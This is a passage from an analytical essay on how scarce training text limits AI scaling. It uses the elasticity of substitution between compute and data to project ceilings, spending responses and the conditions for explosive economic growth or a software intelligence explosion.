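1. As N grows without limit, N^ρ shrinks to zero. With equal weights and D = 1, output approaches (½)^(1/ρ), which equals 2^(σ/(1−σ)).
2. Balanced growth would reach that output by multiplying both N and D by 2^(σ/(1−σ)).
3. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the balanced increase in compute is the square of this, or 4^(σ/(1−σ)).

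The table converts the result to years of balanced growth at fivefold a year.

| σ | Unlimited compute is worth a balanced increase of | Years of balanced growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× (no gain) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4× | 0.9 |
| 0.74 | 52× | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 260,000× | 7.7 |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

The years measure how much progress remains, not how long it takes. With σ = 0.74 and a fixed amount of training text, the first year's worth of progress takes 1.2 calendar years and the second takes another 2.3. Going from 2 to 2.4 years' worth takes almost four more calendar years, and progress never reaches the ceiling.

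The conversion also assumes that training compute would otherwise keep growing fivefold a year. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. If growth in training compute slowed to that pace, a 52-fold increase would represent 4.3 years of balanced growth instead of 2.5.

In the Chinchilla law with equal exponents and a compute-optimal start, limited parameters and limited data contribute equally to the reducible loss, so unlimited parameters would halve it. The 52-fold figure is the balanced compute increase that would have the same effect. Smaller exponents raise σ, and they also raise the ceiling because halving the reducible loss then takes more compute. For example, the newer exponents that Hao and Merrill list give a σ of 0.81 to 0.83 and a ceiling of roughly 400 to 900 times, or about four years of growth.

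Villalobos and colleagues estimated a 100-fold limit, which is within half a year's growth of the 52-fold limit. They expected that reaching it would take 100 to 1,000 times more actual compute, enough to sustain slowing progress for three to six years. That compute estimate looks too low, because with σ = 0.74, a 100-fold increase in actual compute is equivalent to only an 18-fold increase under balanced growth, and a 1,000-fold increase is equivalent to a 32-fold one.

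Under the law that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted, repeating the text raises the ceiling by only a few months compared with a single pass, to 2.8 years. At that ceiling, unlimited compute replaces about nine tenths of the text, which corresponds to a balanced increase of about 96 times. The developer reaches that ceiling with far less compute than with a single pass.

### What better use of text is worth

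A method that makes each token worth k tokens multiplies effective text by k. When compute is abundant, output is proportional to effective text, so it also rises by a factor of k. Balanced growth would need k² times the compute for the same gain. This holds for any elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1, because only text limits output when compute is abundant.

Kim and colleagues' best ensemble did as well as their baseline would with 3.75 times the text. By this rule, that gain is worth 14 times the compute, or 1.6 years of growth. It is worth that much only once text is the main constraint. In the example with σ = 0.74, it is worth 3.2 times the compute at the start and 11 times after five years. The rule also doesn't account for the extra compute an ensemble uses.

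The rule applies only to multipliers on text. The 12-fold gain that Patel and Han attribute to better text collections is already a saving in compute, so squaring it would overstate the gain.

### How companies' spending would respond

The projections so far assume that compute grows at a fixed rate, regardless of how much progress it produces. But a company that gains little from more compute may stop buying it, so σ can also affect growth by changing how much compute companies buy.

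Hao and Merrill derive the most profitable training spending for a firm that has run out of new text. In their model, parameters and tokens work in fixed proportions, so the text alone determines the best model size. If α and β are equal, the best size is proportional to the text, D, and the training run takes a number of operations proportional to D². Dividing by E, the number of operations a dollar buys, gives

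spending ∝ D²/E

Twice the text justifies four times the spending. Better chips reduce spending, because the firm needs the same number of operations and each one costs less. A method that doubles the effective text without adding tokens only doubles spending, since the model doubles in size but still processes the same number of tokens. (The paper's abstract says that spending falls as data efficiency improves, but its theorem implies that it rises.)

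AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, while training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. If the amount of training text were fixed and the model were right, optimal spending on training would fall by a third each year. Hao and Merrill conclude that if today's training runs are limited by data, spending is growing faster than is profitable.

With some substitution the result is milder, because a larger model still improves on a fixed text and cheaper chips make it worth training. Let v be the revenue from one more unit of output. When text is scarce and σ is between 0 and 1:

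1. The output from one more parameter is proportional to (D/N)^(1/σ).
2. Training one more parameter costs 6D/E.
3. The firm enlarges the model until the extra revenue equals the extra cost, which makes N proportional to D^(1−σ) · (vE)^σ.
4. Spending on training is 6ND/E, so

spending ∝ v^σ · D^(2−σ) / E^(1−σ)

At σ = 0, this is Hao and Merrill's result. At σ = 0.74, spending rises as the 1.26 power of text and falls as the 0.26 power of chip performance. If text and v are fixed, a 49% improvement in chips lowers spending by 10%, compared with a third at σ = 0.

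Demand also affects projected growth if compute can partly substitute for data. Under fixed proportions, the best model size doesn't depend on how much customers would pay for quality, because a larger model would be no better. With σ = 0.74, spending holds steady if v grows 15% a year, but v would have to grow more than sixfold a year for spending to keep rising 3.5-fold a year.

A model by Villalobos and colleagues shows the same flexibility before text runs out. It uses the Chinchilla law and assumes that a lower loss raises demand and a higher price reduces it. When demand responds only weakly to price, the most profitable firm trains on close to 20 tokens per parameter. When demand responds more strongly, it trains on about five times as many tokens per parameter, and under some settings 100 times as many. Hao and Merrill's model keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed.

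If companies kept spending constant, better chips would multiply training compute by 7.3 over five years. With σ = 0.74 and a fixed supply of training text, that increase would be equivalent to about one year of balanced growth at the current pace. Projections that assume fivefold growth in compute may therefore underestimate the effect of a text shortage, even with the right σ.

### Starting weights

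Equal weights describe a developer at the compute-optimal split, where a 1% increase in parameters helps as much as a 1% increase in tokens. For other starting points, the ceiling is worth a balanced compute increase of

(1 − s)^(−2σ/(1−σ))

where s is compute's starting weight. With σ = 0.74, this is 10 times if s is one third and 520 times if s is two thirds. Dense models with 10 to 100 billion parameters have a median of 210 tokens per parameter, which makes s about 0.70. Such a developer has a ceiling of about 870 times, or more than four years of growth, because the model is small for its text and has more room to grow.

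The height of the ceiling is thus only as reliable as the starting weights. Whatever those weights are, the odds of compute's weight halve every 1.3 years when σ is 0.74, long-run growth falls to the growth rate of text whenever σ is below 1, and a k-fold gain in data efficiency is worth a factor of k² at the ceiling.

### From loss to useful capability

Balanced-equivalent compute, like σ, is the same for every measure of capability that rises steadily as the loss falls, so the 52-fold ceiling and the 2.5 years don't depend on the choice among these measures.

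The size of the gain depends on the measure. In the historical trend Cunningham and colleagues use, each doubling of compute, with training text also growing, came with a gain of about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A 52-fold increase in compute is 5.7 doublings, or about 26 points. That gain looks modest when expressed as a halving of the reducible loss, but it is a more than hundred-billion-fold increase on a scale where each point multiplies capability by e.

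Capability can also rise without a change in pretraining loss. Kaplan notes that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those scores are on the same index, the 22-point difference is nearly as large as the entire gain from unlimited parameters at σ = 0.74. Capability could therefore keep rising even if a text shortage stalls pretraining, as long as reinforcement learning keeps improving and has enough tasks to learn from.

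Small errors in σ matter most when a forecast depends on reaching a threshold. With frozen text, an ability that requires 60 times the balanced compute is out of reach if σ is 0.74, but possible if σ is 0.76, where the ceiling is 81 times. It is hard to estimate σ that precisely. Nerlove found that even slight changes in the period or definitions produced drastically different estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour.

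Davidson's best guess was that going from partial to full automation of cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. If that means balanced-equivalent compute, and compute and text have equal weights, developers could make this transition with frozen text only if σ were at least 0.87. If σ were 0.74, they would have to make their text at least 14 times as effective, however much compute they had.

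## When can growth become explosive if data is scarce?

If data is fixed, training methods stay the same and σ is below 1, investment in compute cannot keep growth accelerating, because each round improves AI less than the last. Explosive growth then requires either a data supply that grows with the economy or AI research that keeps increasing how much models can learn from existing data. Economists have modelled both possibilities, but the results depend on quantities that nobody has measured well.

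### The standard result

Economists first worked out the conditions for explosive growth with capital (machines, buildings and computers) and labour as the inputs. Suppose the workforce is fixed and the economy invests a constant share of its output in new capital. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between capital and labour:

- If σ is below 1, output approaches a ceiling set by the workforce, and growth stops.
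- If σ is 1, there is no ceiling, but 1% more capital adds less than 1% to output, so growth keeps slowing.
- If σ is above 1, capital can eventually do without labour. Each unit of capital then adds a fixed amount of output, and growth can continue at a steady rate.

Growth is explosive only if its rate keeps rising, which also requires each unit of capital to become more productive. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation by the economist William Nordhaus with a fixed workforce, a σ of 1.25 and capital productivity that rises 10% a year. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant. Once labour hardly matters, capital's growth rate rises by about 10% a year, doubling roughly every seven years.

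Nordhaus (2017) concluded in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that unbounded growth "can only arise with elastic substitution on the supply side", which means a σ above 1 in production. Substitution by consumers isn't enough. If people spend a growing share of their money on the goods that improve fastest, overall growth rises only to the rate at which those goods improve. In production, extra output also pays for more capital, which raises output again.

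Nordhaus tested the theory on US data and found that a singularity was not near. Four of the six trends the theory predicts were moving in the opposite direction. The data predate large language models, so they show little about AI's effects today.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones reached a related result in 2017 by treating AI as the latest form of automation. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) credits them with showing that automating research could raise growth or even cause a singularity under certain conditions. But growth can stay limited even when AI does nearly all tasks, if the remaining ones are essential and hard to improve.

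Explosive growth doesn't require a high σ if the economy can accumulate every essential input. Erdil and Besiroglu consider AI that can replace workers, so that output depends only on capital and technology. Growth then accelerates if

λ/φ + β > 1

Here β is the percentage by which 1% more capital raises output, and λ/φ is the percentage by which 1% more research spending eventually raises the level of technology. The paper puts λ/φ at about 0.32 for the US economy, so β only has to exceed 0.68 for growth to be explosive. The condition doesn't depend on the elasticity of substitution, because no input grows more slowly than the others.

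### Compute grows but data doesn't

An AI company that reinvests its revenue has a similar feedback loop. More compute gives better models, which bring in more revenue, which buys more compute. The loop's strength is the percentage by which 1% more compute increases the speed at which the company adds compute. The growth rate rises if the strength is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

With a strength of 1.5, for example, each doubling of compute takes 29% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 3.4 times the length of the first, and output becomes infinite in finite time. A real company would run out of chips, electricity or customers first, so the result means that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it.

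Suppose the company starts at the compute-optimal split with a strength of 1.5, and its models follow the CES function of parameters and tokens used in the earlier growth projections. If the amount of text grows in proportion to model size, the strength stays at 1.5. If the amount of text is fixed, the strength is proportional to compute's weight, the percentage gain in output from 1% more compute. That weight starts at one half, so the strength falls below 1 when the weight falls below one third. For σ below 1, this happens once compute has grown by a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

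| σ between parameters and tokens | Growth in compute before acceleration ends |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 0.74 | 7.2× |
| 0.9 | 512× |
| 1 or more | acceleration continues |

With σ = 0.74, the company passes this point in little more than a year if compute grows fivefold a year, and sooner if growth accelerates. By the time compute has grown 100-fold, the loop's strength has fallen to 0.5. A σ below 1 therefore allows a temporary burst of accelerating growth, which could be large if σ is close to 1. The starting strength of 1.5 is only an illustration, and a weaker loop might produce no burst.

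A supply of text that grows at a slow, steady rate only delays the slowdown. For the feedback loop not to weaken, the company's growth has to increase the supply of text.

### The condition with several loops

Cunningham and colleagues derive a general condition for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any outside increase in inputs. Cunningham and colleagues add up the strengths of three feedback loops:

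research loop + investment loop + research-compute loop > 1

Each strength is a product of elasticities. Writing e for the percentage effect of a 1% increase, the three terms are:

- **Research loop: e_R · e_A / (1 − e_S).** More capable AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms (e_R), and better algorithms make AI more capable (e_A). The divisor accounts for the effect of past discoveries on new ones (e_S). The harder new ideas become to find, the lower e_S is.
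- **Investment loop: e_Y · (e_C + e_U).** More capable AI raises output (e_Y). Some of that output pays for training compute and data, which raise capability (e_C and e_U).
- **Research-compute loop: e_Y · e_X · e_A / (1 − e_S).** The extra output also pays for compute to run experiments and AI researchers, which speeds up the discovery of algorithms (e_X).

The formula assumes that investment in compute and the creation of new data both rise in proportion to output. It also assumes that neither past discoveries nor the investment loop is enough on its own to accelerate growth.

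Data scarcity most directly affects the sum e_C + e_U. Suppose capability is a CES function of training compute and data, and 1% more of both raises capability by m percent. If compute's weight is s, then e_C is m · s and e_U is m · (1 − s). Their sum is m, the returns to scale, whatever the values of s and σ. So if both inputs grow with output, the condition for explosive growth doesn't depend on σ.

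If the supply of data doesn't respond to output, the data part of the investment loop disappears and only the compute part, e_C, remains. With σ below 1, e_C falls towards zero as compute outgrows data, and so does the strength of the loop. With σ above 1, e_C rises towards m, and the loop approaches the strength it would have if data had grown too. Even then, growth accelerates only if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1.

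Under the Chinchilla law, data only has to grow roughly with the square root of compute to prevent a shortage. If both inputs grew in proportion to output, a developer would soon have more text than it needed, and the strength of the investment loop would depend only on compute.

Whether the supply of data grows with output depends on the kind of data. Web text grows by a few percent a year, however much AI companies earn, but the companies can get more data of other kinds by paying experts or building training tasks. According to Transformer, their spending on outside data rose to billions of dollars a year within two years, compared with tens of billions on compute. By some guesses, they also use about 20% of their compute to generate data. Tom Davidson, now at the research organisation Forethought, told Transformer that he expects spending to solve the data problem.

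Cunningham and colleagues calibrate only the research loop. They estimate that the loop sustains itself if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was unclear, so the gain was about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the gain per point has been rising.

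A shortage of text could raise the 15% threshold. The estimate of e_A comes from a historical trend that may partly reflect growing training sets, so e_A will be lower if text is now scarce and better algorithms save only compute. With σ = 0.74, compute's weight halves after two years of the growth projected earlier. If e_A also halved, the threshold would double to about 31%.

### Data as a by-product of production

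Some data comes from doing the work itself. A self-driving taxi records every trip, and a law firm keeps its past cases. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which all data accumulates this way. They assume that:

- The economy makes a final product from many tasks. Either workers or capital can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper.
- Capital's productivity in a task is proportional to D^η, where D is here the stock of data about that task and η is between 0 and 1. More data always helps, but with diminishing returns.
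- Each unit of work on a task adds one unit of data about it. Data never wears out, and every producer can use it for free.

If capital is fixed, automation eventually becomes very slow. Output in automated tasks is proportional to D^η, and new data arrives at the same pace as output, so D grows as time to the power 1/(1 − η). The share of tasks left to workers shrinks as time to the power −η/(1 − η). In the paper's illustrations η is 0.2, which makes this power −1/4, so late in the process the elapsed time must grow 16-fold for the share to halve.

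This result holds if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1/η, which is 5 in this example. If tasks can replace each other more easily than that, capital may concentrate on the tasks that already have the most data, and automation can stop partway. Farboodi and colleagues show that automation still becomes complete if data about each task also helps with others, directly or through a chain of related tasks.

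The outcome changes completely when the economy can also accumulate capital. For this case, Farboodi and colleagues assume that all tasks are alike and that data about one task is no use for another. Their proof has four main steps:

1. Workers produce data even where capital is unproductive, so the stock of data keeps growing. Capital eventually becomes productive enough for investment to exceed wear and tear.
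2. Investment is a share of output, and new data arrives in proportion to output, so capital eventually grows at least in proportion to data.
3. Output is at least D^η times the amount of capital. Since capital is at least proportional to D, new data arrives at a speed of at least a constant times D^(1+η).
4. The exponent is above 1, so data and output become infinite in finite time.

If η = 0.2 and data grows at exactly this minimum speed, each doubling of data takes about 13% less time than the previous one, and all the doublings together take 7.7 times as long as the first. Farboodi and colleagues also show that households choosing how much to save can keep investment high enough for this to happen.

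The proof is consistent with the returns-to-scale rule. Increasing both capital and data by 1% raises output by 1 + η percent, which is more than 1%, so growth can become explosive even though data alone has diminishing returns.

Farboodi and colleagues call data and capital "strong complements", but they mean that each makes the other more productive. In an automated task, output is D^η multiplied by capital, so σ between data and capital is exactly 1. The result depends on this multiplication. If output were instead the smaller of D^η and capital, then once data became the limit, increasing both inputs by 1% would raise output by only η percent, and growth would slow.

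The capital in this model consists of the machines and AI systems that do the work, not training compute. Farboodi and colleagues start from a scaling law in which models are already so large that only data affects the loss. They assume that productivity rises without limit as the loss falls towards zero, an assumption they call "substantial". Real text has an irreducible loss, so productivity might level off instead. Accumulating capital would then produce steady growth at most.

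Their assumption that useful data grows with output is also generous. A machine that performs the same operation a million times doesn't produce a million equally useful records. Companies may also refuse to share their data. Farboodi and colleagues acknowledge that for tasks AI cannot do at all, companies currently have to hire people to produce training data separately. The model is therefore better evidence about what would happen if useful data grew with output than about whether it will.

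### Better algorithms instead of more data

A software intelligence explosion is a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and improve their own software at an accelerating pace, while compute stays roughly constant. It depends mostly on the research loop, so it doesn't need a growing economy. Forethought argues that data shortages would slow such an explosion without stopping it from accelerating. Its essay distinguishes three kinds of shortage:

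- **Quantity:** too little data of a kind that developers already have, such as encyclopedia articles.
- **Quality:** too few good demonstrations of a skill, such as expert solutions to hard mathematics problems.
- **Coverage:** no data at all on some skill, such as operating the machines in a particular factory.

Forethought doesn't expect the amount of data to be a constraint during the explosion, because better software achieves the same results with less compute and less data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment. And if compute is fixed, developers can't use vastly more data.

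This argument requires software progress to save data as well as compute. When the amounts of both are fixed, σ matters only if progress saves one more than the other, since methods that saved only compute would still be limited by the amount of text. Forethought says it is unclear how much the data efficiency of training has improved, so past progress doesn't show which kind to expect.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how uneven progress can produce a temporary spurt. Suppose training has two necessary stages, and AI can reduce the compute needed for only one of them. Total compute falls quickly at first, but soon the other stage accounts for nearly all of it. Similarly, AI researchers that were good at saving compute but poor at saving data would soon be limited by their dataset.

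Forethought is more concerned about data quality. Developers have improved their data by filtering out bad text, hiring experts and turning existing software into training tasks. These methods all draw on what people already know or have made. AI systems that surpass human experts will have to create better examples themselves, which will probably be harder. Forethought doesn't think this will stop progress, because AI systems could produce better examples by thinking for longer.

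Training data would not cover research techniques that AI systems had just invented. Today's models understand the transformer, the design behind most language models, partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. AI systems could write similar material about a new technique, but this would take compute, and models might understand the technique less well than they understand the transformer.

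### Does the handicap stay the same?

Forethought argues that each of these problems makes every step of progress harder by about the same proportion. Suppose that, without a data problem, AI would take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If a data shortage makes every step take 50% longer, the steps take 6 months and 1.5 months. The second step is still four times as fast as the first, so progress accelerates.

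The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the slowdown from the data shortage staying constant. If the shortage made the first step take 1.5 times as long and the second 6 times as long, both would take six months, with no acceleration. The slowdown does grow when the amount of text is fixed and methods don't change. In the earlier projection with σ = 0.74 and a fixed amount of text, the first year's worth of progress took 1.2 years and the second took 2.3.

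Forethought expects a constant handicap because the stock of human expertise runs out only once. After AI passes the human level, no later step can draw on that stock, so none loses more than the one before. If data instead became gradually harder to improve as AI approached the human level, past trends would already include the slowdown, and progress might speed up afterwards. A constant handicap is plausible for tasks where a computer can check the answers, but less so for knowledge that depends on slow experiments or rare events, where each step might need more new observations than the last.

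Another possible obstacle, which Forethought itself raises, is that some algorithms help only when training runs are large. If algorithmic progress would be half as fast with training compute held constant, the research loop would be half as strong. A loop of strength 1.5 would drop to 0.75, and the explosion would die out. Forethought considers this obstacle very plausible but classifies it as a compute bottleneck.

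Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that support this concern. Pretraining algorithms improved by an estimated factor of about 2.5 a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5 at small scale, where the continuous growth rate was therefore 44% as high. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues suppose that capability equals min(A, C) · C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. If compute is fixed, capability then cannot exceed C², however good the algorithms become.

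Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute were fixed, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs. Similarly, developers had little reason to make training data-efficient while text was plentiful, so past progress may understate what they could achieve if data were scarce.

A reader of Forethought's essay questioned whether the explosion could start before AI learns about as efficiently as people do, because researchers have to keep updating their judgement about which ideas are promising, and each new idea comes with few examples. Forethought agrees that AI will probably still learn much less efficiently than people when it first matches them at AI research, but expects strengths such as speed and large numbers of copies to compensate. If they don't, the research loop can't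 become strong until someone solves the data-efficiency problem by other means.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made a related objection in Transformer before the essay appeared. AI research requires skills such as running huge computing clusters and coordinating many projects, and much of the knowledge involved exists only in people's heads. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, it would take months to collect enough data and longer to learn how to use it. Such delays could add several years to an AI takeoff.

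Expertise can also be scarce in areas where training is entirely digital. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training tasks for AI developers, told Transformer that there are a limited number of top specialists to hire for its work on attacks against AI models, and that trying to expand too quickly would "just produce slop".

These objections are stronger on timing than on whether progress will eventually accelerate. Forethought accepts that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research, but would be surprised if they more than doubled the length of the explosion once it begins. Neither this estimate nor Reed's is based on a measurement, and the experiments so far haven't tested AI systems that run a whole research programme.

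### Weak links in the wider economy

AI research could accelerate without the rest of the economy doing so. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad capabilities needed for most other work. Research on algorithms can accelerate as long as the narrow capabilities keep improving. If the broad capabilities depend on data that is hard to collect, better algorithms will improve them less and less.

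Forethought expects this gap to close quickly because, after a software intelligence explosion, AI should learn about as efficiently as people do and so need far less data for each job. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the recordings would cover more than 300 years of experience. Forethought guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year. It argues that a learning method developed for one kind of task usually works for others, as AlphaZero's did for both chess and Go. Sceptics quoted by Transformer point to self-driving cars, which took decades because developers couldn't safely repeat real-world trials as quickly as they could repeat games.

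Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, explain why even a few hard tasks could hold back the whole economy. They find that capital's productivity in individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's. Automation therefore helps mainly by replacing slowly improving workers with quickly improving machines. But Jones and Tonetti assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, which makes the slowest-improving tasks "weak links".

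If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5 and AI provided unlimited work in tasks that make up 10% of spending, total output would rise by only 11%. If those tasks made up half of spending, output would double, and at 90% it would rise tenfold. This is why Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that faster economic growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit total output. Tasks with little training data could be among the last to be automated.

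Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that Jones and Tonetti's paper suggests output would be 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps becoming detectable after 2100. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) reports that economic growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, because automation could arrive earlier than they allow for.

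Farboodi and colleagues also allow the elasticity between tasks to be below 1, but growth in their model still becomes explosive. When tasks are complements, firms put more capital and labour into those with the least data, and this work generates the missing data, so every weak link eventually disappears. The two models therefore differ more in how long weak links last than in whether they can last forever. For many tasks, that depends on how quickly useful data accumulates.

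### How σ and the supply of data combine

The table covers AI systems whose output pays for more compute. σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and data, which measures how easily one can replace the other. The loops are those in Cunningham and colleagues' condition. For data that grows with output, the table assumes that changing σ doesn't affect the returns to scaling up both inputs.

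| Supply of data | σ below 1 | σ above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with unchanged methods | Growth may accelerate briefly, then dies out as output approaches a ceiling | Growth can continue, and it accelerates if the loop through compute is stronger than 1 |
| Growing in proportion to output | Growth accelerates if the loops through compute and data add up to more than 1 | Same condition |
| Fixed, but better methods keep making it go further | Growth accelerates only if AI speeds up data-saving research enough to sustain the research loop | Growth accelerates if the research and compute loops add up to more than 1, even if methods save only compute |
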